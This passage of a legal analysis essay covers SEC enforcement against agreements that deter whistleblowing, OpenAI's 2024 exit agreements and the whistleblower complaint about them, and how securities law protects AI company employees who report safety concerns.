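J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty for wording alone, $18 million in January 2024, in a case about customers. Between 2020 and 2023, it asked retail clients to sign a confidential release if it had paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. At least 362 signed. The release let them answer questions from the SEC but not contact it first. Moberly found the same gap in most of the employment settlements he collected.

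A brokerage and two affiliated investment advisers settled a similar case that September, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC's Focus on Whistleblower Protection Practices Continues* (2024). The SEC has also used the rule against more blatant deals. In 2017 it accused a Connecticut broker, Leon Vaccarelli, of agreeing to return a customer's money only if she did not discuss the matter with the SEC.

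### Foot Locker

The SEC brought its next case over an agreement, against Foot Locker, on May 22, 2026, sixteen months after the previous one on its list. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people signed Foot Locker separation agreements in return for severance pay. They included senior executives, directors, and employees in finance and legal jobs, who are well placed to notice accounting fraud.

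Departing employees who signed Foot Locker's agreements remained free to report to the SEC but gave up "any award of monetary or other benefits" that might result. The company used several templates for different kinds of departure, and all contained this waiver. The wording resembles a release of discrimination claims, since it also covers "personal relief" that an agency seeks on the employee's behalf.

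Law firms disagree about when Foot Locker removed the waiver. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) says the company removed it completely before SEC staff made contact. Debevoise says some forms remained unchanged until staff contacted the company in June 2024. The SEC's order supports only part of each account. Foot Locker began phasing out the waiver in March 2024, before any contact, but missed some forms, which kept it until June. The order does not give the date of the contact.

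The SEC took account of Foot Locker's cooperation and imposed a penalty of $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. Unlike KBR and BlueLinx, Foot Locker did not have to promise in the order to contact past signers. The SEC credited the company with taking prompt steps to comply with the rule but did not describe them. If those steps didn't include notifying past signers, some of the 148 signers may still think they can't accept a whistleblower award.

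Four days before the order, the SEC had ended its policy, in place since 1972, of requiring defendants who settled to promise not to deny its allegations in public. Foot Locker therefore remained free to dispute the findings.

### What the penalties come to per agreement

The last column of the table shows the penalty per signer, where the number of signers is known. The figures for Health Net, D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan are upper limits, because other people also signed or may have signed.

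| Company | Date of order | Wording | Signers | Penalty | Per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | April 2015 | Legal department's approval to discuss an interview | Unknown | $130,000 | Unknown |
| BlueLinx | August 2016 | Notice or consent, and award waiver | About 160 | $265,000 | About $1,700 |
| Health Net | August 2016 | Award waiver | At least 600 | $340,000 | At most $570 |
| BlackRock | January 2017 | Award waiver | 1,067 | $340,000 | About $320 |
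| Guggenheim Securities | June 2021 | Approval to contact a regulator | Unknown | $208,912 | Unknown |
| Brink's | June 2022 | Written authorization, with a $75,000 charge for breach | 8,000 to 12,000 | $400,000 | $33 to $50 |
| Monolith | September 2023 | Award waiver | 22 | $225,000 | About $10,200 |
| CBRE | September 2023 | No-complaint statement | Unknown | $375,000 | Unknown |
| D. E. Shaw | September 2023 | No exception for the SEC, and no-complaint statement | About 400 leavers, plus new hires | $10 million | At most $25,000 |
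| J.P. Morgan Securities | January 2024 | Clients may answer the SEC but not contact it | At least 362 | $18 million | At most $50,000 |
| Seven public companies | September 2024 | Mostly award waivers | Varied | $19,500 to $1,386,000 each | Varied |
| Foot Locker | May 2026 | Award waiver | About 148 | $148,000 | $1,000 |

It's hard to see a formula in these penalties. Brink's had the harshest clause but paid the least per agreement. The two largest penalties went to financial firms that the SEC supervises directly, but BlackRock, another such firm, paid a small one. Timing explains some of the variation. In November 2024 the SEC's acting enforcement director, Sanjay Wadhwa, drew attention to the rising penalties under the rule, according to The National Law Review's *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule*. Debevoise thinks that Foot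 Locker's $1,000 per agreement may become a benchmark.

The value of a clause to a company is harder to estimate, but the award program sets a minimum for waivers. An award requires at least $1 million in sanctions, so a waiver saves the company at least that much if it stops a tip that would have earned an award in a case against it. A company that was certain to pay Foot Locker's $148,000 would still expect to save money if its waivers had more than a 15% chance of stopping one such tip. If it thought the SEC would find only one in ten of these clauses, a 1.5% chance would be enough.

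At $1,000 per agreement, the penalty alone gives a company little reason to search its old templates. The company would also face legal fees and embarrassment. Few companies probably weigh these things, since most of the conduct in these cases looks like neglect.

NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement* proposes to change that by treating every contract as a separate violation, at $510,962 or $1,116,140 each. Even at the lower figure, Foot Locker would have owed about $76 million and Brink's at least $4 billion. A regulator is unlikely to fine a company $4 billion over a hiring form. A modest fixed penalty per agreement, plus a duty to notify everyone who signed, would be easier to defend and would help signers more.

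### Does the SEC punish harmless drafting?

Lawyers who advise companies have complained about these cases from the start. Holland & Knight (2015) discussed KBR under the heading "A Penalty in the Absence of Misconduct". After the BlackRock case, Snell & Wilmer's *The SEC Expands Enforcement Program Based Upon Standard Corporate Separation Agreements* objected to substantial fines "based solely on 'boilerplate' language". Pillsbury made a similar point about Foot Locker, where there was no apparent fraud, no investor harm and no obvious benefit to the company.

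The SEC's defenders can reply that the agency rarely learns of employees whom an agreement has deterred from reporting. It learned of the Anheuser-Busch InBev employee, who stopped cooperating for fear of having to pay $250,000, only because that employee was already talking to its staff. Had the employee signed the agreement before contacting the SEC, the SEC would probably have recorded that it knew of nobody who had stayed silent, as it did with KBR. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) accuses the SEC of over-enforcing the rule, but accepts that the rule exists to prevent interference before any harm occurs.

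This reply could be given even if the clauses deterred nobody, so it doesn't show how much they matter. The notices to past signers could help measure that. Brink's alone agreed to try to reach thousands of people. If the SEC counted how many of them then sent in a tip, and how many said they had held back because of the agreement, it would have much better evidence than it has offered so far.

The complaint is weak when a clause forbids contact with the SEC. An employer has good reasons to protect customer lists but none to keep evidence of fraud from the SEC, and an exception takes only one sentence. After KBR, any company with a securities lawyer could have known this. The complaint is stronger in a case like Foot Locker's, where the agreement permitted reports and the company had begun removing the waiver unprompted. A penalty in such a case might discourage other companies from looking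 for old mistakes, though $148,000 is probably too small to have much effect either way.

### Cases and awards since 2025

The SEC brought 456 enforcement actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, reportedly the lowest total in about 20 years. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists whistleblower-rule cases among the types that were conspicuously absent. The SEC's own list includes two cases from that year, but both came before Atkins became chairman. One was mainly about a scam involving historical bonds, and the other was mainly about flaws in the investment models of the hedge fund manager Two Sigma.

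Under Atkins, the SEC's enforcement leaders have put fraud first and promised "quality over quantity". Troutman Pepper Locke see the Foot Locker case as proof that whistleblower protection remains a priority under both parties, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one small settlement. Gibson Dunn contrast the case with the previous administration's sweeps and mention no other case under the rule in the first half of 2026. No further order seems to have followed by early December. The SEC still considers award waivers illegal, but it doesn't appear to be searching for them as it did in 2024.

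Awards have fallen too. The SEC paid $255 million in 2024 and only about $60 million in 2025. It awarded nothing in the last three months of 2025, according to Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers*. The article also reports that denials had reached a record and that Atkins has spoken of the program's "perverse incentives". Payments recovered somewhat in 2026. By early August the SEC had denied 38 claims and ordered 18 awards worth at least $80 million, by Gibson Dunn's count. But two awards made up about $70 million of that.

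Annual totals are a rough measure because a few large cases dominate them and an award can come years after the tip. But an employee deciding whether to report will still care about her chances of being paid. The hypothetical employee with $2 million of vested equity had an expected award of $50,000, just above her expected loss of $45,000. If she now thinks the SEC is half as likely to pay her, her expected award falls to $25,000 and she stays silent, even though she hasn't signed a waiver.

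## OpenAI's departure agreements

Most of the companies in the SEC's cases offered departing staff something extra for signing, usually severance pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI offered its departing staff nothing extra, but they had to promise never to criticize the company to be sure of keeping equity they had already earned. That equity could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI was a private company worth $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), and its employees often received most of their pay as equity.

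### From the equity grant to the exit papers

OpenAI's employees held units in Aestas Management Company, a holding company with a stake in Aestas, LLC. The units normally vested over four years. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, dated April 10, 2023, set some of their terms. Under section 7.5(c), on page 51, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, the company would reduce their units to zero, including the vested ones.

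A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. Section 7.5(c) does not mention criticism or secrecy, so an employee who read it closely would have expected an ordinary waiver of legal claims. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used that discretion to add other promises. A departing employee could have objected that OpenAI had no right to demand a promise of silence in return for the units, because such a promise is not a release of claims. That seems a good argument, but an employee would have needed a lawyer and some courage to make it.

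When someone resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a short letter repeating the 60-day condition. The General Release itself was much longer. The employee gave up all existing legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, and accepted these duties:

- To keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family.
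- To disclose no proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer. The definition covered OpenAI's "practices", "staffing" and "philosophies" as well as its trade secrets.
- To make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This duty had no end date and no exception for true statements.

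If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. A long-serving employee could lose many times the $75,000 in Brink's agreement.

The release lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days, although the equity agreement allowed 60. Some employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. According to Vox, an OpenAI representative told one of them, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Anyone who missed the deadline could presumably have asked for a new copy, but few people would risk millions of dollars on getting one.

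One former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him he would be excluded from future share sales. This was a serious threat because OpenAI's units did not trade on any stock market. Holders could sell only in occasional tender offers, in which approved buyers purchase units from staff, and section 7.9 let the manager of Aestas decide who could take part. A person excluded from every sale would still own the units but might never get any money for them.

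The equity agreement also let OpenAI remove a holder whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel that person's units at its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI could force most former employees to sell their units back at fair market value, which would end their share in any later growth.

### The Vox reports and Kokotajlo's refusal

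These terms became public in May 2024, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that departing staff had to accept a lifelong ban on criticizing the company or risk losing their vested equity, and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it.

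Piper could name one person who had refused. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level general ability. He had about $2 million in equity at stake, according to TIME, and he estimated that this was about 85% or more of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

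The hypothetical employee with $2 million of vested equity could hope that her employer would never act against her, but under the terms of his exit papers, Kokotajlo would lose all his vested equity if he refused to sign, even if he never criticized anyone. It's not surprising that most of the former employees in Piper's reporting signed.

### How OpenAI's leaders responded

On May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on social media. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

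Four days later, Vox published the documents with their signatures. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. The release bore the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about how the clauses had got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge.

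Altman's signature is weak evidence that he knew what page 51 said, because chief executives sign many long documents drafted by their lawyers and he may never have read that page. Kwon's position is harder to defend. The letter he signed is short and states the condition in one plain sentence, and a general counsel is responsible for stating such conditions correctly.

One former researcher, Todor Markov, concluded that Altman had lied. According to Futurism, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known of the clause, and the leaked documents appeared immediately afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov repeated the accusation in a declaration supporting a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The judge declined to accept the brief. Markov's declaration shows how the episode affected his trust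 in Altman, but it doesn't prove that Altman knew of the clause.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never cancelled any vested equity may well be true. If so, even Kokotajlo kept his units, though he had resigned expecting to lose them. But the main complaint would still stand, because a company has no reason to cancel the equity of people who sign under threat of losing it.

### The release of former staff

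On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize the employee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Piper later wrote that the exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the former OpenAI leaders who had founded Anthropic. If so, the release excluded some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

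Former employees compared the emails OpenAI had sent them in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), an online post that encouraged people to say publicly if they were free to speak. OpenAI had told some of them that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". It had released others only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on recruiting its staff. One of these, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, realized that he still couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so he asked human resources for permission before announcing that he was free. According to Piper, people who signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, though OpenAI released those who asked.

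Some recipients also doubted that an email was enough, because the release could be changed only by "a writing signed by the Parties". OpenAI would probably struggle to enforce a promise after telling people in writing that it wouldn't, but a signed amendment would have been easy to send and would have removed the doubt.

OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements in place. A former employee now at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, thought these did more than non-disparagement clauses to stop criticism about safety. Most of what an employee learns at work is confidential, so a non-disparagement clause adds little except where the criticism rests on public information. OpenAI also kept its powers over share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, but the statement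 did not commit OpenAI to keeping it that way.

### Public criticism and reports to the authorities

Piper's reports were about public criticism and describe nobody who wanted to contact a regulator but held back. The release treated these two kinds of disclosure very differently. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the release prevented an employee from "giving information to" any state or federal agency, and the arbitration clause repeated this. Neither passage required employees to get permission or give notice, so an employee could have signed the release and sent it to the SEC the next day, along with confidential information. On this point, OpenAI's form was better than KBR's or Guggenheim's.

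The exception had several weaknesses, however. It sat in a paragraph about lawsuits, while the duties it qualified came pages later with narrower exceptions of their own. The secrecy paragraph allowed disclosures that the law required, but that wording alone would not cover a voluntary report. The non-disparagement paragraph allowed employees to obey an order from a government agency but required them to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing. In February 2023, the SEC had penalized Activision Blizzard for a similar notice requirement.

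The phrase "any state or federal agency" also leaves out Congress and foreign regulators. The exception applied only to the release. The confidentiality agreement that employees had signed when they joined remained in force separately, so if it lacked an exception for regulators, paragraph 5 did not clearly supply one.

The agreements were ambiguous about whether employees waived SEC whistleblower awards. Employees gave up any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf, and the arbitration clause waived further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. This wording was less explicit than Foot Locker's, and an SEC award fits neither description, so the release probably did not waive one. But an employee with a week to decide and no lawyer could easily have thought it did. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements that July.

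The release may also have affected people working for the authorities themselves. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreements and listed former staff who had moved to the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. Several people on the original list had never signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, doubted that officials would feel constrained in their formal duties, since they have other reasons to avoid disparaging companies. He is probably right about most of them. But the secrecy term meant that an official who had signed could not tell the government, so the government could not manage the conflict of interest.

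### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to go further. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

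The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law would not help much because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". They asked companies to commit to four principles:

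1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff take concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
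4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when other routes had failed, and the company can't take back a published secret. The signatories tried to address this by agreeing to use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. The second principle matters most for regulators, because an anonymous channel directly to them would let an employee report a danger without first working out whether it breaks a law.

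OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal, so neither gave staff the route to regulators requested in the letter. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024) reports that in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about its whistleblower protections and asked whether the federal government would need to intervene.

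### Anthropic's clauses and the companies' published policies

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, including them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and was now removing them because their routine use conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, he wrote, even if a secrecy clause had previously prevented it, and Anthropic would still honor its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Anthropic's staff had much less to lose than OpenAI's, but the secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to interpret a former employee's silence.

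Some companies have since published the internal policies under which staff can raise concerns. OpenAI (2024) released a three-page version in October 2024, the first from any company training the most advanced models. In a later survey, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI both said they had policies but did not publish them. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic described its policy in some detail, including protection for external reports. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, by January 2026 Anthropic had published a narrower policy on breaches of its own safety commitments, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no policy.

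That month OpenAI (2026) replaced its policy with a much longer one. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including the SEC, Congress and any government body authorized to receive reports. They do not need to notify OpenAI in advance, and the company promises not to retaliate against reports made in good faith. The policy also directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". It lists AI safety concerns as a separate category, which covers dangers that involve no violation of law, and staff can raise these concerns anonymously through the company's Integrity Line.

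This carve-out is far clearer than paragraph 5 of the old release. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI also noted that the policy contains no binding language to make its promises enforceable beyond what the law already requires. An employee whom OpenAI punished for a report in violation of the policy might therefore have no claim for breach of contract.

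The policy is also less clear about what an employee can hand over. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorized disclosure to third parties and taking documents out of OpenAI's systems "unless protected by law". OpenAI (2026) says on its website that current and former employees are still prohibited from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. An engineer who wants to show a regulator the test results behind a safety concern therefore has to know which disclosures the law protects.

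Former employees are in an even weaker position. The policy defines OpenAI's personnel as its employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to it. It extends protection to former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. An engineer who left the San Francisco office in 2023 would have to rely on the law, any exceptions in her old agreements, and the email she received in May 2024.

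## The complaint to the SEC and how far its rule reaches an AI company

In June 2024, a few weeks after Vox published OpenAI's departure papers, one or more current or former employees complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. On July 1 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a letter about the complaint to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. Congress received a copy, and reporters got it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

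The complaint and the contracts attached to it are not public. Its details must stay confidential to protect the investigation, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. Outsiders therefore know the allegations mainly through Kohn's letter and his statements to the press. Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, quotes him describing the contracts as ones that staff signed to get a job, severance pay or other money, so they probably include more than the exit papers that Vox published.

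### The four allegations

Kohn listed four faults in OpenAI's agreements and cited earlier SEC orders for each.

| Alleged fault | SEC orders Kohn cited |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses had no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations | Brink's |
| Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim Securities, Brink's |
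| Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret | J.P. Morgan Securities |
| Staff had to waive whistleblower awards | BlueLinx, Health Net, BlackRock, HomeStreet, Gaia |

The precedents are strongest on consent, since KBR and Guggenheim both paid penalties for making staff ask permission. It's less clear that OpenAI did the same. Its published release required written consent to disclose proprietary information but let staff give information to any state or federal agency. Kohn may have relied on another document, such as the confidentiality agreement that new employees signed, or he may have thought the exception too well hidden to count. If he relied on the release alone, OpenAI could fairly cite the exception in its defense.

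The award waiver raises a similar doubt. The SEC had already penalized five companies over such waivers, including HomeStreet, a bank, and Gaia, a video streaming company. But the published release was ambiguous about whether employees waived awards. The SEC would need to find a clearer waiver in one of the unpublished contracts or be willing to penalize an ambiguous one.

The J.P. Morgan order closely matches the secrecy allegation, because the bank's clients also had to hide the existence of the agreement they signed. But the agreement also barred clients from initiating contact with the SEC, so it is unclear how much of the $18 million penalty was for the secrecy. The Brink's order matches the non-disparagement allegation less closely, since the SEC objected mainly to a confidentiality clause. The same reasoning should still apply, because accusing a company of fraud disparages it.

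Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that Kohn also alleged that staff had to tell OpenAI about their communications with regulators. Kohn told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law without recognizing their right to report to the government. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under trade secret law for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee for misusing its trade secrets, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act.

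Kohn thought the agreements might also break federal laws against obstruction of justice. He pointed to a provision that makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to harm someone in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. That looks like a stretch for a contract nobody has used against anyone, because the crime requires an intent to retaliate and all departing employees sign the form, whether or not they have reported anything.

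### What the whistleblowers wanted

Kohn asked the SEC to take four steps:

- Make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contains a nondisclosure clause.
- Make it notify all past and current employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously.
- Fine it for each improper agreement.
- Direct it to correct the chilling effect of its past practices.

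He expected OpenAI to reply that it had already changed its terms. He pointed out that the SEC had penalized KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its form and contact the people who had signed it. Foot Locker's case has since strengthened this argument, because the company started removing its waiver before the SEC contacted it.

The fine per agreement depends heavily on which precedent the SEC follows. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed exit agreements. At Foot Locker's $1,000 each, 500 agreements would cost OpenAI $500,000, which is too little to earn the whistleblowers an award. At J.P. Morgan's rate of at most $50,000, they would cost up to $25 million, and at the lower of NYU's proposed figures, about $255 million. The whistleblowers' most useful request was probably the notice to past employees, which would have cost OpenAI almost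 nothing.

According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the complaint also asked the SEC to investigate any misconduct that the agreements might have deterred employees from disclosing. Kohn did not say whether the complaint identified any such misconduct.

### OpenAI's reply and Grassley's questions

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected "employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This addressed one of the four allegations. She did not mention consent, secrecy or awards, and she did not deny that the old agreements contained those terms. OpenAI did not publish the policy until that October. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) could not establish whether the older agreements were still in effect.

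On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman. His staff had asked OpenAI for records twice in July. He now asked three questions, with a deadline of August 15:

1. Has OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests has it received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and did it permit each disclosure?
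3. How many SEC investigations has it faced since 2023, on what basis, and how did they end?

The second question was a good test of the consent allegation, because a record of such requests would show that staff believed they needed permission. An answer of "none" would be harder to interpret, because an employee who wants to report the company to the government is unlikely to ask the company first.

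Another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, replied that OpenAI's policy protected the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She added that the company had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had updated its documents. Grassley's office said it had received none of the documents it requested, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). No later written answer to Grassley appears to be public.

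OpenAI did answer a different group of senators, who had asked about its safety commitments. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, Jason Kwon repeated the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements in that letter, so Bourgeois was not quite right to say "all".

### What happened to the complaint

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but he did not describe the response. The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists.

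No SEC action against OpenAI over its agreements appears to be public as of early December 2026. That doesn't show whether or how the complaint was resolved. The SEC may have decided that the published exception was good enough. It may have closed the matter because OpenAI had already changed its terms, or lost interest after Gensler left in January 2025. It could also still be investigating. Its order against Foot Locker came almost two years after the company stopped using its waiver in June 2024.

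The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty. For exit papers that staff signed in May 2024, just before OpenAI changed its terms, the deadline is about May 2029. For the oldest agreements, it has passed. OpenAI may have to reveal more before May 2029 because it filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A company that offers shares to the public must disclose material legal proceedings, including any it knows a government agency is planning. But a penalty at the Foot Locker rate would be far too small to be material for OpenAI.

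### An engineer who reports that investors were misled

Rule 21F-17 applied to OpenAI in 2024 even though it was a private company. The SEC had already enforced the rule against another private company, Monolith, and OpenAI had outside investors who could be victims of securities fraud.

Suppose a private AI company raises money by telling investors that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities for six weeks before release. A testing engineer knows that the latest model got one week. (Press Herald reports that an OpenAI representative described squeezing the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week in 2024. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and the report was not about statements to investors.)

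To win a fraud case, the SEC would have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement in connection with the sale of securities. It would usually also have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The statement would also have to be material, which under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Six weeks of testing might well be important to someone investing in a company that one disaster could ruin.

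The testing engineer doesn't have to prove any of this. Rule 21F-17 forbids her employer to stop her from reporting a possible violation to the SEC. She may receive an award for her report, and if the company fires her for making it, she can sue under the Dodd-Frank Act.

Her report might do little for safety, though. The SEC can fine the company and make it correct what it told investors, but it can't order five more weeks of testing or keep the model off the market. The company could comply with securities law by telling investors that it now tests for one week.

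### An engineer who reports a dangerous model

At another company, a biosecurity engineer finds that a new model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. Her managers decide to release the model anyway. The company has told investors nothing about how it tests for this danger, and no law forbids the release.

The biosecurity engineer has probably not found a securities violation. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, a company is liable for leaving out a fact only if the omission makes something it said misleading. If the engineer calls the SEC, her employer can argue that her report had nothing to do with securities. Rule 21F-17 doesn't apply if she instead calls an agency that deals with biological threats.

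Her other defenses are weaker too. Trade secret law gives immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law, but she doesn't suspect one. A court might still refuse to enforce her NDA on public policy grounds, but she would have few statutes to cite. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter to the same gap.

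She would have much the same case as the testing engineer if the company had specifically promised investors that it would never release a model with this ability. A general claim to care about safety would help her less, since courts tend to treat such statements as too vague to mislead anyone. But she may not know what the company told its investors, because private companies usually share investor documents in confidence and an engineer has no reason to see them. To claim protection from retaliation, she must reasonably believe that her information relates to a possible securities violation, which is hard to judge without reading those documents.

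The SEC could still help the biosecurity engineer indirectly. A clause broad enough to silence her would also cover the testing engineer, so the SEC could penalize the company for deterring reports of fraud. The company might then add a carve-out for all staff that allows reports to any agency, as KBR and Brink's did. Kohn wrote his letter with this wider aim, wanting AI staff to know that they could also go to other federal and state authorities. But a company could still insist on a carve-out that names only the SEC, and the clause would then still silence the biosecurity engineer.

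Kohn tried to close this gap by citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as making every federal agency responsible for reducing AI's risks. The argument was weak even before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, because an executive order can't extend the SEC's powers beyond what Congress gave it.

### What changes when an AI company sells shares to the public

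On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must file before it can sell shares to the public. The SEC declared it effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 that day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record belonged to SpaceX, which also develops AI and went public in June.

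Rule 21F-17, SEC awards and the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation already applied to Anthropic as a private company. Going public mainly adds the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on retaliation, which covers companies that have registered shares with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. The October filing alone did not bring Anthropic under the Act, since the duty to file reports begins when the registration takes effect.

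| | Private AI company | Listed AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that impedes reports to the SEC | Forbidden by Rule 21F-17 | Same |
| Retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud to the SEC | Employee can sue under Dodd-Frank | Employee can use Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud only to a manager, Congress or another federal agency | Generally no claim under either Act | Employee has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley |
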